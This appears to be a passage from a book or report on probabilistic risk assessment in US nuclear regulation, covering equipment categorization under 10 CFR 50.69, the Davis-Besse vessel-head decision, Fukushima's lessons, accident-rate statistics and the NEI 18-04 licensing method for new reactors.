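The guideline has owners rank equipment separately for internal accidents, fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown. The same thresholds apply to each hazard for which the plant has a PRA. If the plant has only a screening study for a hazard, everything the study relies on counts as safety-significant. For example, a tornado barrier the study relies on stays safety-significant even if tornadoes are rare at the site and the equipment behind it hardly matters. An owner with a tornado PRA could show that the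 barrier is unimportant. Owners therefore get more relief if they build better models, and an owner without a model is less likely to relax requirements on important equipment by mistake.

Where several PRAs exist, the owner also calculates an average importance, weighted by each hazard's share of CDF. Suppose fires contribute 6×10⁻⁶ at the invented plant and everything else 2.4×10⁻⁵. A pump with an F-V of 0.01 for fires and 0.001 for everything else has an overall F-V of

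(0.01 × 6×10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 2.4×10⁻⁵) ÷ 3×10⁻⁵ = 0.0028

The pump is important in fires but falls below the threshold overall, so a panel of experts may decide that its significance is low.

### Defense in depth and pipes

Safety-related equipment that ranks low then has to pass a check that uses no importance measures. For each design-basis event in which the plant needs the part, the analyst removes it, along with any identical backups in the same system that also rank low, and counts what is left. The more often the event happens, the more has to remain. (A train is a set of equipment that can do the job alone.)

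| How often the event happens | Example | What must remain |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Reactor shutdown | Three different trains, or two systems with backups |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Loss of the grid | One train and one system with backups |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Loss of one safety-related DC supply | Two different trains |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | Large pipe break | One automatic system with backups |

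The invented plant loses the grid about once in 33 years. Without its two diesels it would have only the portable generator, so the diesels would fail this check even if a mistake in the PRA had ranked them low. Other checks cover the containment. For instance, a valve on a pipe wider than 2 inches that opens directly into the containment atmosphere generally stays safety-significant if it helps seal the containment.

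Pipes and tanks need a separate method because PRAs often leave out their failures. Under methods the NRC had already approved, analysts assume that a pipe breaks and estimate the probability that core damage would follow. If that probability is above 10⁻⁴, the pipe is safety-significant, no matter how unlikely the break is.

In 2023 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research organization, proposed also considering how often pipes break. A pipe whose failure would certainly damage the core could then rank low if it was expected to break less than once in 100 million years. NRC staff objected that an owner might repair a RISC-3 pipe with lower-quality materials with unknown failure rates, and the original frequency estimate would then no longer apply.

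EPRI replied in its *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025) that severe consequences are not the same as high risk, and that its break frequencies came from operating experience through 2020. But it also tightened its proposal so that a pipe would be safety-significant if its breaks contributed more than 10⁻⁶ a year to CDF, or if a break would lead to core damage more than one time in 100. (The limits for large early releases are ten times lower.) The second limit helps protect against a bad frequency estimate. A pipe just below it would have to break about once in 10,000 years to contribute 10⁻⁶ a year to CDF. Under the original proposal, a pipe whose failure was certain to damage the core could contribute that much by breaking once in a million years.

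### The panel and the combined test

A panel chosen by the owner makes the final decision. Its members must together have expertise in PRA, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. They ask, for example, whether emergency procedures rely on a part as the only way to do something. They can raise a low ranking, but they can't lower a high one that came from the PRA for internal accidents, a screening study or the defense-in-depth check. This limit matters because the panel members are normally the owner's own staff, and the owner saves money on every part that goes into RISC-3.

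NRC staff expected a panel to spend three days on an average system. One cooling system that Helander describes has 5,329 components, so panel members can't look closely at each one. They mainly judge how important the system's functions are to safety, and rely on engineers to match components to functions.

Thousands of parts that each have little effect on risk can have a large effect together. Before finishing, the owner raises the failure rates of all the low-significance equipment in the PRA at once, typically by a factor of 3 to 5, and compares the resulting increase in risk with the ΔCDF and ΔLERF limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. This calculation has to include every system sorted so far.

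Suppose the owner puts 100 valves like the one above into RISC-3, and each is involved in different accidents. Together they contribute 2×10⁻⁶ a year to CDF. If they all become three times as likely to fail, CDF rises by 4×10⁻⁶, or by 8×10⁻⁶ if they become five times as likely. Both increases are acceptable at a plant with a total CDF of 3×10⁻⁵. With 200 such valves and a factor of five, the increase would be 1.6×10⁻⁵, which is too large, so the owner would have to keep some of them in RISC-1 even though every valve passed its individual tests.

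After the initial sorting, the owner has to review plant changes and operating experience at least once every two refueling outages, update the PRA if necessary, and check whether RISC-3 failure rates are approaching the values in the combined test. If they are, the owner must change either the treatment or the classification.

In practice, the process relaxes much more than it tightens. Helander gives results for three systems at a US boiling-water plant with several reactors:

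| System | Safety-related parts sorted | Moved to RISC-3 | Other parts raised to RISC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual heat removal | 3,082 | 1,405 (46 percent) | 27 |
| Main steam | 1,763 | 948 (54 percent) | 294 |
| Ventilation | 1,404 | 1,398 (99.6 percent) | 1 |

Across the three systems, about 12 parts lost special treatment for every one that gained new attention. Many RISC-3 parts may be trivial, but there are so many that much depends on the assumption that they will remain reasonably reliable.

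### How much reliability falls

Critics of the 2003 draft pointed out that nobody had measured what happens to reliability when special treatment ends. Some wanted each owner to establish a reasonable upper bound on the effect, both in design-basis accidents and in worse ones. Industry commenters cited a study that found similar failure rates for commercial and safety-related equipment. The NRC declined to rely on the study because nobody had submitted it for formal review and a single study of that kind could not support such a broad conclusion.

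The NRC conceded that reliability might fall by an amount that was hard to predict, but said the rule didn't depend on an exact figure. Careful sorting limits the importance of each part, the combined test limits the total increase in risk, and monitoring shows whether equipment is getting worse. It also added a requirement that the treatment of RISC-3 equipment be consistent with the assumptions behind the sorting.

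This is a reasonable strategy, but the guideline bases the factor of 3 to 5 on two considerations, not on measurements of equipment without special treatment. The resulting increase in risk must stay within the NRC's limits, and monitoring must be able to detect a change of that size. The combined test therefore shows how much deterioration a plant could tolerate, and the owner depends on monitoring to find out whether the actual deterioration is greater.

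The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that a plant would notice a substantial rise in failures long before a whole population of parts became that unreliable. This argument is convincing for a plant-wide decline. Suppose workers test 4,000 parts once a year, and each part fails on average once in 1,000 tests. The plant would normally see about 12 failures in three years, which is roughly the time between reviews if it refuels every 18 months. If every part became three times as likely to fail, it would see about 36.

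The argument is much weaker for a single type of part. A hundred valves with the same failure rate and test schedule would normally average 0.3 failures in three years. If they became three times as likely to fail, the expected number would be 0.9, and there would still be about a 40 percent chance of seeing no failures. In Regulatory Guide 1.201, NRC staff similarly criticized the guideline for letting owners wait until the expected number of failures in a group had doubled before looking into a trend, which may not be practical for equipment that rarely fails.

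Ordinary tests also can't show everything that special treatment was meant to ensure. The NRC rejected some industry commenters' view that opening and closing a valve would be enough to show that it worked. Experience with motor-operated valves had shown that a valve can pass such a test and still be unable to close against the flow and pressure of an accident. Similarly, a seal that would fail in hot steam can pass every routine test for 20 years.

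The most serious gap concerns failures shared between systems. Suppose two pumps of different designs, in different systems, back each other up. Each fails once in 100 attempts, and the plant needs them only after other failures that happen about once in 1,000 years. The failure of both pumps then adds 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ a year to core damage frequency (CDF). Each pump has a Fussell-Vesely importance (F-V) of 0.0033 and a risk achievement worth (RAW) of 1.33, so both rank low. If both become five times as likely to fail, CDF rises by 2.4×10⁻⁶ a year, which is acceptable.

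But suppose the owner buys cheaper lubricant for both, and a bad batch disables both with a probability of 0.01. That adds 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ a year, about four times the increase in the combined test. The common-cause threshold would flag a pair of identical pumps in one system, but PRAs don't normally include common-cause failures across systems. The guideline says that differences in design and surroundings make such failures negligible. In Regulatory Guide 1.201, NRC staff told owners not to rely on the guideline's discussion of this when they plan RISC-3 treatment. The staff wrote that the combined test can't address these failures or known forms of deterioration, and that owners must control them through treatment, monitoring and repairs.

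Some evidence suggests the actual loss of reliability will be small. The $842 flow guides at South Texas were identical to the $34,000 ones, and EPRI reports that plants generally prefer to replace RISC-3 parts with the same kind of part because it takes less work. If the part is the same, the owner mostly loses documentation and oversight, which still matter if they would have caught a bad batch.

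Inspections have not settled the question. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2021), issued 17 years after the agency adopted the rule, tells inspectors to examine three to five systems that an owner has sorted. They check that the owner followed the approved process, corrected defects in RISC-3 equipment and looked for common causes. After two refueling outages, they check whether the owner has used the new failure data. Inspectors can discover a badly run program this way, but the procedure says it is difficult to establish cause and effect between changes in treatment and changes in reliability.

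### Finland's one-way version

Finnish regulators also require owners to compare safety classes with PRA results, but they use the comparison mainly to raise requirements. Helander describes a system in which designers use deterministic rules to assign equipment to one of five classes. If the PRA shows that equipment in a low class is important, the owner may have to move it to a higher class, but the owner generally can't use a low PRA ranking to move equipment down. In the comparison for one Finnish plant at the construction-license stage, the normal medium-voltage power supply had high importance in the PRA but no safety classification.

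An omission from a PRA therefore has different consequences in the two countries. In Finland, it can keep an important part in a class that is too low, but it doesn't normally remove protection the part already had. In the United States, it can also help remove special treatment from a part that needs it. The drawback of the Finnish approach is that owners keep strict requirements on equipment that may hardly matter.

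## What the models left out: Davis-Besse, Fukushima and the accident record, 2001 onward

In 2001 the NRC used PRA to decide whether to let a plant keep running when it probably had a leak, a decision its guides did not cover. Earlier that year, cracks had turned up in reactor vessel nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. These nozzles pass through the vessel's head, the thick steel cap on top, and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. If a crack runs far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel can eject the nozzle, leaving a hole 2 to 4 inches wide through which the reactor loses coolant.

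### A request to wait

On August 3, 2001, the NRC asked owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refueled at the end of March 2002. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the NRC knew at the time that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and that three of them had cracks of the dangerous kind. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had leaks too.

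The plant's technical specifications allowed no leakage of this kind. But NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the plant down. They instead drafted an order that cited a potentially hazardous condition. The staff had no guidance for such an order, so they used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which is meant for owners who want to change a license. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the guide's five principles. A late-November staff assessment, quoted by the antinuclear group NIRS, put ΔCDF between 1.1×10⁻⁶ and 1.3×10⁻⁴ a year. The low end is just above the guide's limit for a very small increase, and the high end is 13 times the level at which the staff would normally refuse to consider a request.

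The NRC never issued the order. At the end of November FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature by 7 degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle came out, and shut down by February 16. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official told GAO the measures were "window dressing". Staff did think the operator would help, but FirstEnergy had planned to give the job to someone who already had other duties.

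### How the NRC calculated the risk of waiting

The risk estimate was a product of three numbers:

added probability of core damage = nozzle ejections per year × chance that an ejection leads to core damage × fraction of a year

Three engineers who advised GAO reconstructed the calculation. FirstEnergy had started from five similar plants, which had 16 leaking nozzles in 15 reactor-years, or about 1.1 per reactor per year. It then estimated how often a leaking nozzle would crack all the way around before anyone noticed, assuming that inspections miss one leak in 20.

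| | FirstEnergy | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle ejections per year | 2.58×10⁻³ | 2.0×10⁻² |
| Chance of core damage after an ejection | 2.7×10⁻³ | 2.7×10⁻³ |
| Added CDF per year | 7.0×10⁻⁶ | 5.4×10⁻⁵ |
| Added probability over seven weeks (0.13 year) | 9×10⁻⁷ | 7×10⁻⁶, rounded to 5×10⁻⁶ |

The NRC's frequency was higher because its staff gave no credit for an earlier inspection. They first estimated 3.4×10⁻² and then lowered it to 2.0×10⁻², explaining in 2004 that they had wanted a best estimate rather than a 75th-percentile one. Without that reduction and the rounding at the end, the result would have been 1.2×10⁻⁵. An industry guideline that the staff apparently consulted set 10⁻⁵ as the largest acceptable temporary increase. Each adjustment may have been reasonable, but together they more than halved the result and brought it below that limit. Nobody calculated the uncertainty or recorded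 the reasons for the adjustments at the time.

GAO and the NRC still disagree about whether the estimate was acceptable. GAO compared 5.4×10⁻⁵ with the guide's ceiling for ΔCDF, 10⁻⁵ a year, and concluded that the risk was too high. The NRC (2004) replied that 5.4×10⁻⁵ was only an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed running the plant for a whole year. Averaged over the year, seven weeks of extra risk came to about 5×10⁻⁶, below the ceiling.

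The NRC is right that seven weeks of risk is not the same as a permanent increase. But a short period of high risk can look small when averaged over a year, which is why Regulatory Guide 1.177 has a separate limit for single outages. In the 1998 edition that limit was 5×10⁻⁷. The NRC's estimate for the delay was ten times higher, so the delay failed this test even though it passed the one for permanent changes. NRC officials told GAO that they had allowed much higher temporary risks at other plants.

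### What the calculation missed

After the shutdown, workers found cracks about the size the staff had predicted. On March 7, 2002, they also found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Boric acid in the coolant leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through 6 inches of steel. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a stainless steel lining held back the coolant. The lining was about 0.2 inches thick at that spot, was not designed to hold pressure, and had begun to bulge and crack.

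The calculation left out the possibility that a leak could corrode the head. The NRC staff thought that water leaking at 600 degrees Fahrenheit would flash to steam and leave dry, harmless crystals, but evaporation concentrates the acid in the remaining liquid. The analysts also considered only cracks running around a nozzle, because those can eject it, and left out cracks running along it, which rarely eject it but do leak. FirstEnergy had excluded the four nozzles at the center of the head because it considered them not susceptible to the cracks that can eject a nozzle. Three nozzles at the center turned out to have cracks through the wall, and one of them also had a crack running around it.

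Engineers already knew this could happen. An industry study in 1987 had found that concentrated boric acid could corrode up to 4 inches of steel a year, and French regulators had recognized the problem during the 1990s. In a 1994 memo, NRC staff concluded that leakage from a cracked nozzle could corrode the vessel head, but they did not treat it as urgent because the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. The nozzle at Davis-Besse had probably been leaking for six to eight years. An NRC inspector at the plant saw a photograph of rust on the head but did not understand what it meant.

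The NRC argued that any risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the owner. Its staff had understood that FirstEnergy had cleaned the head during earlier outages, and at the six similar plants the leaks had left small dry deposits without causing corrosion. This is a fair defense of the people involved, but it weakens the case for PRA as a basis for credit. The NRC wrote in its evaluation of the decision that the delay had preserved defense in depth because all three barriers against a release were intact and reliable, but one of them was nearly gone. The engineering judgment meant to guard against mistakes in the PRA depended on the same false belief about the vessel head.

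### How close the plant came

Since 1979 the NRC has calculated how likely events at operating plants were to lead to core damage through further failures. The agency says it began this precursor program in response to the Lewis committee's report. For Davis-Besse, the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added probability of core damage over the year before the shutdown at 6×10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. The NRC classes anything above 1 in 1,000 as significant.

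Besides the cavity, the reason included two faults that FirstEnergy had found by late 2002. Loose paint and insulation could have clogged the sump, a pit in the containment floor from which pumps recirculate spilled coolant. The high-pressure pumps would have failed if debris had reached them. Both faults dated from the plant's construction.

| Input | Earlier model | Precursor analysis |
|---|---|---|
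| Small loss of coolant | 5×10⁻⁴ a year | 0.17 |
| Medium loss of coolant | 4×10⁻⁵ a year | 0.015 |
| Large loss of coolant | 5×10⁻⁶ a year | 0.03 |
| Sump fails after a large loss of coolant | 5×10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| High-pressure pumps fail during recirculation | Unlikely | Certain |

The chance of some loss-of-coolant accident that year was about one in five. The most important sequence is a large break, a clogged sump and operators who fail to restore the flow, which the analysts expected four times out of five:

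0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.8×10⁻³

That one path accounts for most of the total. The hole in the reactor vessel head would have been far less dangerous with a working sump, and a bad sump matters little unless the plant loses coolant. The risk estimate for the sump problem alone was between 10⁻⁶ and the middle of the 10⁻⁵ range.

If the risk had been constant throughout the year, seven weeks of it would come to about 8×10⁻⁴, roughly 160 times the NRC's 2001 figure. The modeled part of the NRC's figure held up well, since the later estimate for nozzle ejection was 0.01 a year, half what the staff had assumed.

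The 1-in-170 figure is uncertain. Analysts relied on expert judgment for the cavity's size and growth, and varying their assumptions about the sump moved their results from the middle of the 10⁻³ range to the high 10⁻² range. GAO's consultants describe similar disagreement over the lining. An early calculation by Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that the lining could have held twice the operating pressure and had at least a year left before it would burst. Oak Ridge later machined a cavity into a spare vessel head and ran two tests. The lining burst at 2,700 pounds per square inch in one test and at 2,000 in the other, which is below Davis-Besse's operating pressure of 2,185.

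### Who was at fault

The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. He also found that the staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting, and had accepted FirstEnergy's safety measures without fully understanding them or documenting why. In a letter published as NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), the commissioners called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading." They pointed out that the cracks were as predicted and that the staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. They accepted that the staff should have documented the decision sooner.

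GAO could neither confirm nor refute the claim about money because the NRC had kept no record of key meetings. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its written reasons a year after the decision. Officials also gave GAO conflicting accounts of how much the PRA had mattered. One had relied largely on the estimate, while another had ignored it.

For more than ten years, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have made the vessel head easier to inspect, mostly because of its cost. NRC inspectors looked less closely because they regarded the company as a good performer. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions and find a way to monitor how seriously owners take safety. The NRC declined both recommendations. It replied that its processes were already robust, and that assessing an owner's safety culture was subjective and came too close to managing the plant. By March 2004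 it had also indefinitely postponed a study of how to assess the risk from passive components such as vessel heads, because it lacked staff and money.

### Fukushima and the flooded basement

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant with six reactors. The three reactors that were running shut down as designed, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high swept over the site. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for a tsunami of about 6 meters. The water flooded the basements that held most of the diesel generators, the electrical switchgear and some of the batteries. The three reactors that had been running melted down over the next few days.

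Risk analysts were familiar with blackouts before Fukushima. In the final results of the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, blackouts accounted for nearly half of the CDF from internal causes at Peach Bottom, which has the same general type of reactor as those that melted at Fukushima. But blackout models usually assumed that diesel generators fail for mechanical reasons, that batteries last for some hours, and that grid power soon returns. Japan's safety guidelines went further and allowed designers to ignore long blackouts, on the assumption that workers could repair the power lines or the emergency supply.

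The blackout frequency calculated for the invented two-diesel plant, 1.35×10⁻⁵ a year, left out floods. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood would drown both diesels and the switchgear, so that power could not be restored in time. Floods would then add 10⁻³ blackouts a year, 74 times the original figure. A third diesel in the same basement would make no difference. The result would depend almost entirely on how often such a flood happens, which is the number analysts know least about.

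Analysts who drop floods from a PRA under a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ a year need to be confident about an event expected once in a million years, but Japan's written records of tsunamis go back less than 1,500 years. A tsunami in 869 had run far inland on the coast north of the plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 meters was possible at the plant, but the company treated the figure as hypothetical and asked for more study. Its risk studies had concentrated on failures that begin inside the plant.

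Analysts also modeled one reactor at a time. If a flood that melts all three reactors on a site comes once in 100,000 years, each reactor's PRA gives a meltdown frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, which looks good. Someone who treated the three as independent would put the chance of all three melting in the same year at 10⁻¹⁵, when it is 10⁻⁵. At Fukushima, the reactors also made each other's accidents worse. Explosions at damaged reactors wrecked hoses and cables that workers had laid for the others, and radiation drove crews away. A PRA that credits operators with restoring power in time normally assumes they have only one emergency to deal with.

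One diesel generator at Unit 6 survived, which was air-cooled instead of seawater-cooled and stood in a different building. It kept both Unit 5 and Unit 6 safe, so diversity in cooling and location gave more protection there than any number of identical generators in the basement could have.

### What the Commission adopted and declined

Four months later, an NRC task force published *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011), which made 12 recommendations. *NRC Releases Near-term Report of Fukushima Task Force* (Baindur, 2011) reprinted them. The second recommendation was that plant owners should reevaluate their protection against earthquakes and floods and upgrade it where necessary. In March 2012 the NRC told owners to redo their earthquake and flood analyses. It also ordered them to keep portable pumps and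 generators for accidents beyond the design basis, fit better instruments to spent-fuel pools, and improve the containment vents at boiling-water reactors like those at Fukushima.

The Commission was less willing to require filters that would trap radioactive material when operators release pressure through those vents. NRC staff recommended filters in 2012, partly on the basis of defense in depth, although their own cost-benefit calculation did not support them. In 2013 the Commission required sturdier vents but not filters, and in 2015 it ended work on a further rule.

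A calculation of this kind depends directly on how often cores melt. To take invented figures, suppose that a filter costs $15 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage in a core melt, and that the plant has 20 years left to run. At a CDF of 2×10⁻⁵ the expected benefit is

2×10⁻⁵ × 20 × $10 billion = $4 million

which is not worth the cost. At 2×10⁻⁴ it is $40 million, and the filter is a bargain.

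The task force's first recommendation was the most ambitious. Miller and colleagues wanted a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework" that balanced defense in depth with risk, with explicit requirements for accidents beyond the design basis. In August 2011 the Commission told the staff to handle it separately from the others and report back in 18 months, according to the NRC. Satorius (2013), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*, sent the commissioners the staff's answer that December. The staff proposed to

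- create a category of events just beyond the design basis, with its own requirements,
- set out what the Commission expects of defense in depth, and
- clarify how far the NRC can rely on voluntary industry programs.

The staff expected only "modest safety enhancements" from these, according to their briefing slides (NRC, 2014). The agency's outside advisers on reactor safety agreed that the new category needed no new rule. But according to the NRC, they thought a policy statement on defense in depth would be valuable only if the Commission also gave clear direction to build a risk-informed framework around it.

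In May 2014 the Commission turned down two of the three proposals. Kearney (2017), in *The NRC's Regulatory Framework (Recommendation 1)*, reports that it told the staff to reconsider them within a broader risk-management project, and that no further action would follow under the Fukushima program. The result of that project, in March 2016, was an instruction to describe defense in depth more precisely in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which produced the seven considerations in Revision 3. US plants got more equipment and new flood studies after Fukushima, but the division between design-basis accidents and everything else changed little.

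### Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three well-known core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, or 2×10⁻⁴ a year. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the number of them follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number m, which is the rate times 15,000,

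chance of three or more = 1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2)

| True rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 3 | 58 percent |
| 10⁻⁴ (the NRC's CDF limit) | 1.5 | 19 percent |
| 5×10⁻⁵ (the Reactor Safety Study) | 0.75 | 4 percent |
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.3 | 0.4 percent |

The accident record is therefore compatible with a worldwide average at the NRC's limit, but very hard to reconcile with an average of 2×10⁻⁵. The NRC's model gave a point estimate of 2.0×10⁻⁵ for Davis-Besse, although the mean, which allows for uncertainty, was 5.1×10⁻⁵.

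Published estimates differ mainly because researchers count different things. In *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012) counted four reactors that melted down with a major release of radiation, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. They left out Three Mile Island, where little radiation escaped. Four meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years is about one in 3,600, which they rounded to one in 5,000. Counting each Fukushima reactor separately makes sense for measuring fallout, but the three meltdowns were not independent, so the Poisson formula no longer applies. Adding the partial meltdowns at early prototypes and gas-cooled reactors would raise the rate further.

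Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted every event that cost more than $20 million. They found that the rate had fallen since the 1970s to about 0.003 per reactor-year. But a few accidents accounted for most of the total cost, and they estimated an even chance of another one at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. Risk estimates also depend on how much weight they give to recent years. In a simple average, going from two accidents to three raises the rate by half. Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a model that gives recent years more weight and found that Fukushima raised the risk for the following year tenfold.

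A calculation made in 2011 is also biased, because people tend to calculate accident rates just after an accident. Reactors have since run for roughly another 6,000 reactor-years without a core melt. Including those years weakens the result, but not by much. Over 21,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents is 35 percent at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and 0.9 percent at 2×10⁻⁵.

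Defenders of PRA reply that the record mixes very different plants. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed, Three Mile Island happened before the reforms it prompted, and Fukushima had a weak sea defense. Their argument is logically sound. If a tenth of reactors had a core-melt rate of 10⁻³ per reactor-year and the rest had 10⁻⁵, the average would be about 1.1×10⁻⁴, and most plants would be about ten times safer than that average. US experience alone can't settle the question, because one core melt in roughly 3,700 reactor-years by 2011 is compatible with any rate from about 1.4×10⁻⁵ to 1.3×10⁻³.

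But an owner who makes this reply has to show that the plant belongs to the safe group, usually by citing its PRA, and before March 2002 Davis-Besse would have appeared to belong to that group too.

The precursor result gives the defenders some support, though. If one event as serious as Davis-Besse happened among 100 US reactors every 20 years, such events would add 6×10⁻³ ÷ 2,000 reactor-years, or 3×10⁻⁶, to the average yearly CDF, which is small next to typical totals. But the calculation covers only faults that someone found in time.

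### Total risk and small changes

In *Beyond our imagination* (2011), M. V. Ramana, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, draws on these events to argue that severe accidents will be far more frequent than PRAs predict, because nobody can list every way a complex plant might fail. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), John Downer, a sociologist of technology, describes four defenses that experts use to protect the credibility of risk assessment after a disaster: that analysts never claimed what people took them to claim, that the failed plant was unlike others, that people broke the rules that analysts assumed they would follow, and that analysts have since fixed the problem. Each may be true of a particular accident, but Downer objects that people can use them after any accident, so no accident ever counts against the method.

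The NRC's response to Davis-Besse fits his third defense fairly well. The agency said that risk assessments assume owners provide accurate information, and that it had received none. But owners will sometimes provide bad information, so a frequency calculated on the assumption that they won't doesn't apply to the actual plant.

George Apostolakis, an engineer who helped develop PRA, answered much of this criticism in advance. In *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004) he conceded that the method handles some things badly or not at all, including operators' mistakes during an accident, software, safety culture, and errors in design and manufacturing. He argued that it is still valuable because analysts examine thousands of accident sequences together and find dependencies that a system-by-system review would miss, and because regulators never base a decision on the numbers alone.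 He later served as an NRC commissioner, and the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) lists him among the five who voted on the task force's first recommendation.

Ramana and Downer have the better argument about total risk. Leaving out an accident can only lower the calculated total, and most accidents so far have followed paths that analysts had left out or thought negligible. A claim that a plant's true CDF is 10⁻⁶ deserves very little confidence. This affects any decision that depends on the total, such as whether a vent filter is worth its cost, or whether a plant is far enough below 10⁻⁴ to be allowed a small increase.

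Apostolakis's case is much stronger for comparing options and for small changes. A tsunami that would flood the diesel generators no matter how often workers tested them adds the same risk before and after a change in testing, so it cancels out of ΔCDF, like the shared fuel in the testing example. The historical record can neither confirm nor rule out an increase of 10⁻⁶.

This cancellation fails if the change affects something the analysts left out. Davis-Besse's owner asked for a small change, seven more weeks of operation, and corrosion that was missing from the model continued throughout. The NRC wanted the owner to look for cracks, but workers also found a hole left by the corrosion. A PRA credits an inspection only with finding the kinds of damage in the model, so it understates the safety benefit lost when an owner inspects less. The understatement is probably worst for old pipes and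 vessels, where the next problem is likely to be a kind of damage that nobody was looking for.

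## Licensing a reactor from its own risk assessment: the NEI 18-04 method, 2017 onward

At existing plants, the traditional rules came first and owners later used PRAs to relax some of them. Developers of some new reactors now build a PRA while designing the plant and use it to choose the accidents that the plant must withstand. An accident left out of the PRA can therefore be left out of the licensing basis too.

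### Why the old accident lists fit badly

An applicant with a water-cooled design can start from the accidents in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, but many of them make little sense for other designs. A large pipe break is a serious accident in a water-cooled reactor because the hot, pressurized water flashes to steam and can leave the core uncovered. A sodium-cooled reactor doesn't have this problem, because liquid sodium stays far below its boiling point at close to atmospheric pressure. But sodium burns in air, and a list written for water-cooled reactors doesn't include sodium fires. Some other designs dissolve their fuel in molten salt. "Core damage" has no obvious meaning when the fuel is already liquid, so core damage frequency (CDF) can't be a common measure of risk across designs.

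The Licensing Modernization Project, which the utility Southern Company led and the Department of Energy helped pay for, circulated draft papers on a replacement in 2017. NEI first published the resulting method, NEI 18-04, as *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019). The NRC endorsed a slightly later revision with clarifications but no significant exceptions in Regulatory Guide 1.233, *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020). The method is voluntary and works within existing rules, so applicants still need exemptions from requirements that don't fit their design.

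Designers begin with older techniques, such as asking how each part could fail and what would follow, to produce a first list of events and a provisional choice of safety equipment. They then build a rough PRA, use it to improve the design, and repeat until the list of events stops changing. Starting early saves money, because moving a cooling duct is much cheaper on a drawing than after construction. NEI calls PRA the only tool that can systematically identify the events peculiar to a new design, which slightly overstates its role, since the older techniques supply the first list.

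The finished PRA should cover equipment failures, external hazards, every source of radioactive material on the site, and accidents that involve several reactors at once. The NRC has noted that users of the method must also perform Level 3 analyses, which contain the uncertainties that owners of existing plants can avoid by using CDF and LERF.

### Event categories and the dose target

Analysts group similar accident sequences into families and add up the frequencies within each family. They then use the family's mean frequency, counted for the whole plant rather than for each reactor, to assign it to one of three categories of licensing-basis event.

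| Category | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 10⁻² or more | 0.1 rem divided by the frequency, up to a maximum of 1 rem |
| Design-basis event | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 1 rem at the frequent end, 25 rem at the rare end |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 5×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | 25 rem at the frequent end, 750 rem at the rare end |

The dose is what a person at the site boundary would receive in the 30 days after a release begins. Natural background radiation gives people about 0.3 rem a year, and 750 rem received over a short time would kill most people.

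Together the target doses form the frequency-consequence target, a descendant of Farmer's limit line. It consists of straight lines on a graph with logarithmic scales. For a frequency *f*, the two lower parts are approximately

design-basis events: target dose = (10⁻² ÷ *f*)^0.70 rem

beyond-design-basis events: target dose = 25 × (10⁻⁴ ÷ *f*)^0.64 rem

For events rarer than 10⁻² a year, the target's frequency limit falls proportionally faster than the dose rises. An event with a dose of 25 rem has to be 100 times rarer than one with a dose of 1 rem.

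NEI and the NRC both say the target is only a way to judge which events and equipment deserve attention, not a limit on what the agency will accept. In practice the target is hard to distinguish from a limit, because a designer must classify as safety-related whatever keeps design-basis events within it. The NRC's advisory committee has described the target as a curve of acceptable dose limits.

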